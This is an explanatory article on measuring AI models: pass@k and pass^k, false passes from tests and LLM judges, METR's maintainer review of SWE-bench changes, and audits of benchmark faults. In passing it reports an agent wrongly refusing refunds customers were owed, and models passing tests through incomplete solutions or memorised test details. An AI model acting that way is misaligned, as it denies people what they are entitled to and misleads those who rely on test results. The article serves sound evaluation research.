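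Hariri and colleagues prove that this method ranks models in the same order as their average accuracy when all of them make the same number of attempts. It also provides a measure of uncertainty that works even with few attempts. In a simulation with 30 questions, two models had true success rates of 60.8% and 62.1%. The method put them in the right order 84% of the time after 80 attempts at each question, and 95% of the time after about 199.

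The starting assumption pulls every estimate towards 50%. A model that fails all four attempts at every question still scores 17%, so the score isn't a pass rate. Evaluators can start from an older version's results instead, which helped in simulations with few attempts but made the ranking worse when the old results had too much weight. The uncertainty estimate covers only the questions in the test and doesn't account for the choice of those questions. The method can also handle partial credit, so it suits rubric scores.

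### False passes accumulate

Suppose a judge or test passes 5% of wrong answers and its errors are independent. A model that gets a task wrong 50 times will still receive at least one pass with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. On a benchmark where it can't solve any task, its pass@50 would be about 92%.

pass^k has the opposite problem, because one false fail is enough to spoil a perfect record. With a false-fail rate of 5%, an agent that always succeeds would have a pass^10 of only 60%.

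Real errors are rarely fully independent. If a test can't detect a particular mistake, a model that keeps making it will pass every time, but the gap won't help a model that never makes it. So a low average false-pass rate doesn't show how fast false passes will accumulate on a given task. The evaluator has to check passed attempts from the full set, especially on tasks with few passes.

False passes also make up a larger share of passes on hard tasks, where fewer attempts are correct. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had human experts recheck mathematics answers that an automatic checker had passed. The experts judged 28% of the answers wrong on problems that took two attempts to pass, 35% on those that took three or four, and 49% on those that took five to eight. Two LLM judges also found more errors on the harder problems but missed many, marking only 24% and 13%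 of the answers wrong in the hardest group.

### Can anyone pick out the correct attempt?

pass@k counts a task as solved if a correct attempt exists, but a user benefits only if someone can find it. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of having an "oracle" choose the best attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, a version of Codex with extra training produced a program that passed the tests on 77.5% of HumanEval problems. When the researchers instead chose the program to which the model had given the highest average probability per token, only 44.5% passed. A user without the tests would have got something closer to the second figure.

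Choosing an attempt with an imperfect test creates a further gap. Suppose each attempt at a task has a 2% chance of being correct, and the test passes every correct attempt but has the same 5% false-pass rate. A user keeps trying until an attempt passes or the attempts run out.

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one attempt is correct (true pass@k) | 2% | 18% | 64% |
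| At least one attempt passes the test (recorded pass@k) | 7% | 51% | 97% |
| The user ends up with a correct attempt | 2% | 15% | 28% |

After 50 attempts, the recorded score is 97%, but the user gets a correct answer only 28% of the time and a wrong answer that passed the test 69% of the time. More attempts can't raise the user's success rate above 29%, because only 29% of passing attempts are correct.

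Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found such a limit in practice. They took programs that had passed HumanEval's tests and ran them on a larger set of tests, where those from weaker models failed more often. For some of these models, even the passing programs were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could close the gap.

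They then weighed the benefit of each correct program against the harm from each faulty one that passed the tests. The best number of attempts was often below ten, and for a weak model it could be zero if a bug did more harm than a correct program did good. The models are from 2024 or earlier, but the limit applies to any model whose wrong attempts can pass the tests. The tests also check only whether a program works, not whether its maintainers would accept it.

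Having an LLM judge check each attempt several times doesn't necessarily help. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an invented example in which 40% of attempts are correct and the judge accepts 90% of those. Of the wrong attempts, 60% are convincing and have a 75% chance of passing any one check, while the rest have a 5% chance. With one check, 56% of accepted attempts are correct. With a majority vote over many checks, this falls to 50%, because the convincing wrong attempts almost always pass.

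Choosing the most common answer needs no judge, but it fails when correct answers are rare. In an experiment in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a model attempted each of a set of mathematics problems 10,000 times. On many problems, it was only occasionally right, so a vote could choose a more common wrong answer.

### When pass@k is the right measure

pass@k describes what a user will get when a reliable check can identify a correct attempt and the failed ones do little harm. The clearest case is a formal proof. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so a mathematician can let a model try 100 times and keep the one that works. The value of k should match the number of attempts the user can afford. A pass@100 score says little about someone who will make three.

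The measure is also useful for finding out whether a model can do something at all. A developer who wants to train a model on its own successful attempts needs at least one success per task. An attacker trying to break into a computer may need only one success in total, so a low pass@1 would be poor reassurance against that risk.

Pass^k is more informative than pass@k when every attempt affects somebody. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for tasks such as customer service, where an agent has to follow the same rules in every conversation. An agent that wrongly refuses two refunds before granting the third has a perfect pass@3, even though two customers didn't get refunds they were owed.

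A tenant who asks the housing charity's chatbot about withholding rent gets one answer and probably can't tell whether it is right. The charity should therefore look at pass@1, and at pass^k to see whether the advice stays sound when other tenants ask the same thing. If it generates ten answers and has an LLM judge choose one, its advisers should grade the chosen answer, since that is the one the tenant will read.

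## Does passing an automatic test mean that an expert would accept the work?

A test can pass a wrong answer, and it can also pass work that meets all its requirements but isn't good enough to use. Software is a good field for measuring the gap between passing tests and being accepted by experts, because experts, called maintainers in open-source projects, already decide which changes a project accepts.

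The best-known test of AI agents on such work is SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that Bjarnason and colleagues ran repeatedly to measure the effect of luck. It has 500 problems from 12 Python projects. As Brand and Denain (2025) explain in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an agent gets a description of a problem and the project's code as it stood before a person fixed it. The agent's change must then pass both the tests that failed because of the problem and those that passed before and should still pass. About 90% of the problems would take an experienced engineer less than an hour.

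### Asking the maintainers

In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. The changes covered 95 of the 500 problems and came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers either accepted each change or asked for revisions, and gave their main reason. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each change, though they may sometimes have guessed from the style.

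For the main result, the maintainers reviewed only changes that had passed the tests, and METR counted those that failed as rejected. To check this assumption, they also looked at failed changes for 27 problems and found valid work for only one.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human-written changes. Years earlier, the projects had accepted all of them, but this time the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by the 68% rate for human-written changes. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, the model's adjusted score is 34 / 68 = 50%. The table shows averages for the five models, calculated from the gaps METR published.

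| | Average of five models |
|---|---|
| Changes that passed the tests | 58% |
| Changes that maintainers accepted | 23% |
| The same, adjusted for the human baseline | 33% |

The maintainers' acceptance rate was 35 points below the test score before the adjustment and 24 points below it after. Using the adjusted figures, the tests' false-pass rate was a little over a third.

### How far to trust the adjustment

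METR's division applies the error-rate correction for LLM judges to the maintainers. It is correct only if they wrongly reject 32% of good changes and never accept a bad one. If they also accepted 10% of bad changes, the true rate in the example would be (0.34 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.32) = 41%, not 50%.

The baseline is also uncertain, because it rests on only 47 changes. The true acceptance rate for human work could be from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted score in the example between 43% and 63%. METR's intervals don't include this uncertainty. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, since these are now part of their projects, and that would make the AI changes look worse by comparison. But even with a baseline of 54%, the average gap would still be about 16 points, so the main finding doesn't depend on the exact baseline.

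A baseline like this is useful outside software too. The housing charity could mix some of its advisers' own answers to tenants into the chatbot answers that the advisers grade. If the advisers reject a third of each other's answers, a chatbot that has a third of its answers rejected may be doing as well as they are.

### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes that had passed the tests. Some didn't properly fix the problem, some broke other code, and some were badly written, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. More tests could catch many of the first two kinds but few of the third, because badly written code can behave exactly like good code.

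The reasons for rejection varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes failed to solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 got more changes past the tests, but maintainers rejected many of them for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

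METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. The models had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work in response to a reviewer's comments. Better prompts might also have solved many of the quality problems. The maintainers reviewed the code without continuous integration, the automatic tests and style checks that normally run on every proposed change. In the models' favour, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally expect a contributor to write.

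It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but this could be chance. Among only the models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, the trend went the other way. Since every model in the study dates from 2024 or 2025, the 24-point gap may not apply to current models.

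### Tests that reject correct work

An automatic test can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly of two kinds:

- **Too narrow (35.5%):** the tests require a particular way of solving the problem. In one case they load a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentions. A correct solution that uses another name fails.
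- **Too wide (18.8%):** the tests check for things nobody asked for. One problem describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

These faults give a greater advantage to models that remember the problems from training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, so the models had evidently seen this material in training. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

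OpenAI later audited that one as well, in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew the recommendation.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the benchmark | 500 | 731 |
| Problems examined closely | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that an automatic filter flagged |
| Faulty, according to engineers | 82 (16% of the benchmark) | 249 (34%) |
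| Faulty, according to AI agents and a researcher | – | 200 (27%) |

For SWE-Bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each flagged problem and formed an opinion before seeing the automatic analysis, which limits its influence on their judgment. Both totals could be too low, since neither audit looked closely at the rest of the benchmark.

The engineers also thought that 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro's problems had tests that check too little and can let an incomplete solution pass. The best score on the benchmark had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the problems are broken, as OpenAI estimates, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may come from incomplete solutions, and others from guessing or remembering what the tests required.

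Earlier estimates for SWE-bench Verified were lower. Brand and Denain examined 40 problems that five leading systems had all failed, judged 14 of them invalid, and put the rate for the whole benchmark at 5% to 10%. METR found valid work rejected on one problem in 27, but with so small a sample the true rate could be as high as 19%, and METR did not choose the changes it checked at random. The studies also counted different things. A faulty test rejects valid work only when somebody submits a valid solution of the kind it rules out, so METR's count could miss some faulty tests.

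### Building the maintainer's standard into the grader

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to build an automatic grader that applies maintainers' standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of the company's benchmark, which has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. The projects' maintainers wrote the tasks and grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task.

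Some criteria are blockers, meaning a maintainer would refuse a change that failed any of them. The rest concern qualities such as readability and carry different weights. A change that fails even one blocker scores 0%. Otherwise, its score is the percentage of the total weight carried by the criteria it meets. Because no change can score above 100%, an average score of 45% means that at least 45% of the changes, and probably more, passed every blocker.

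The grader combines several methods:

- Ordinary tests check whether the change works and whether it breaks anything else.
- The grader runs the tests that the agent wrote on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. If they pass, they don't detect the problem.
- Limits on scope check that the agent hasn't changed files or lines it had no reason to touch.
- On complex tasks, an LLM adapts the tests to the agent's solution, for example to the function names it chose. This addresses the "get_annotation" fault.
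- An LLM judge compares the code with written criteria on matters such as style and design.

One task asks for a new function, LOG_WARNING, that prints every warning in a program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the same place. The result looks the same to a user, so a test of the output would pass it. But if somebody later changed where the function sends its warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. This is a blocker under the maintainer's criteria.

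Each task's author tests the grading criteria by trying to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, then writing a valid but unusual one to see whether the grader wrongly rejects it. The author also writes four solutions of different quality to see whether their scores are far enough apart. Other developers and a Cognition researcher review every task, and researchers solve some themselves.

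These checks are sensible, but the people doing them know the criteria. Lu and colleagues don't report a blind comparison like METR's, in which maintainers decide which changes to accept without seeing the grader's verdicts. They do report an 81% improvement over other benchmarks, but they describe it in one place as fewer false passes than SWE-Bench Pro and in another as fewer errors of both kinds. They say only that the figure comes from analysing agents' attempts, so it is hard to know who decided which verdicts were wrong.

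Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blocking criteria. Many of these criteria concern thoroughness. For instance, if the same bug exists in two places and the request mentions only one, the agent should fix both. The table shows scores for five of the eight models in Cognition's comparison.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
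|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |

Cognition has an interest in these results because it also develops SWE-2, which it promoted using the older version of the benchmark in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). But the new version ranks the company's own model lower, in sixth place instead of third.

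### Work without a checkable answer

METR often describes a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The choice of grader can change this figure a lot. In the maintainer study, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. Both numbers are rough because most SWE-bench problems are short.

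*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, the abilities models need for AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. The researchers, who work at METR, had added much longer tasks to their tests, and some that need more judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises two of the judgment tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

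The first result needs a baseline, as the maintainers' verdicts did. A score of zero is less damning if METR's staff would also reject most designs by human researchers. The second result matters for LLM judges because when no test can settle whether work is good, someone has to assess the reasoning itself, and the models did this worse than people on this task. Measuring progress on such tasks takes expert time, and more of it as the work gets longer.

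### Is the expert's verdict the right standard?

If maintainers reject a third of the changes their own projects once accepted, their verdicts can't be a perfect measure of quality. Standards may have changed since the original decision, or a different person may have made it. The maintainers also saw the code without the original discussion.

Most of the human changes that the maintainers rejected were probably close to acceptable. On average, the maintainers rated the 47 human changes as 90% of the way to something they would accept, and they rated about 85% of those changes at 80% or more. When METR counted any change rated above 80% as a success, the unadjusted gap between tests and maintainers shrank from 34.9 to 23.8 points. So part of the gap reflects how strictly maintainers treat small flaws, but much of it remains.

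The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest after adjustment. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest changes, so that figure may reflect one person's strictness as much as the project itself. The two scikit-learn maintainers reviewed different changes, so the study can't show how often two maintainers would agree. Having both review some of the same changes would have helped separate real faults from personal taste.

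Maintainers can also be too lenient. In 80% of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project accepted. Some solutions may differ only because the task asks for something else, but Cognition's reviewers often found subtle flaws in the accepted code. In one case, an AI agent found a security hole in it. A judge trained to predict maintainers' decisions would learn to approve such code.

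How much weight the maintainer's verdict should carry therefore depends on what a project wants to measure. The maintainer's decision is the right measure of how much reviewing an agent will save, because a change that the maintainer sends back takes up time even if the objection is a matter of taste. But the maintainer's approval is only evidence that the code is secure, and a working attack should outweigh it.
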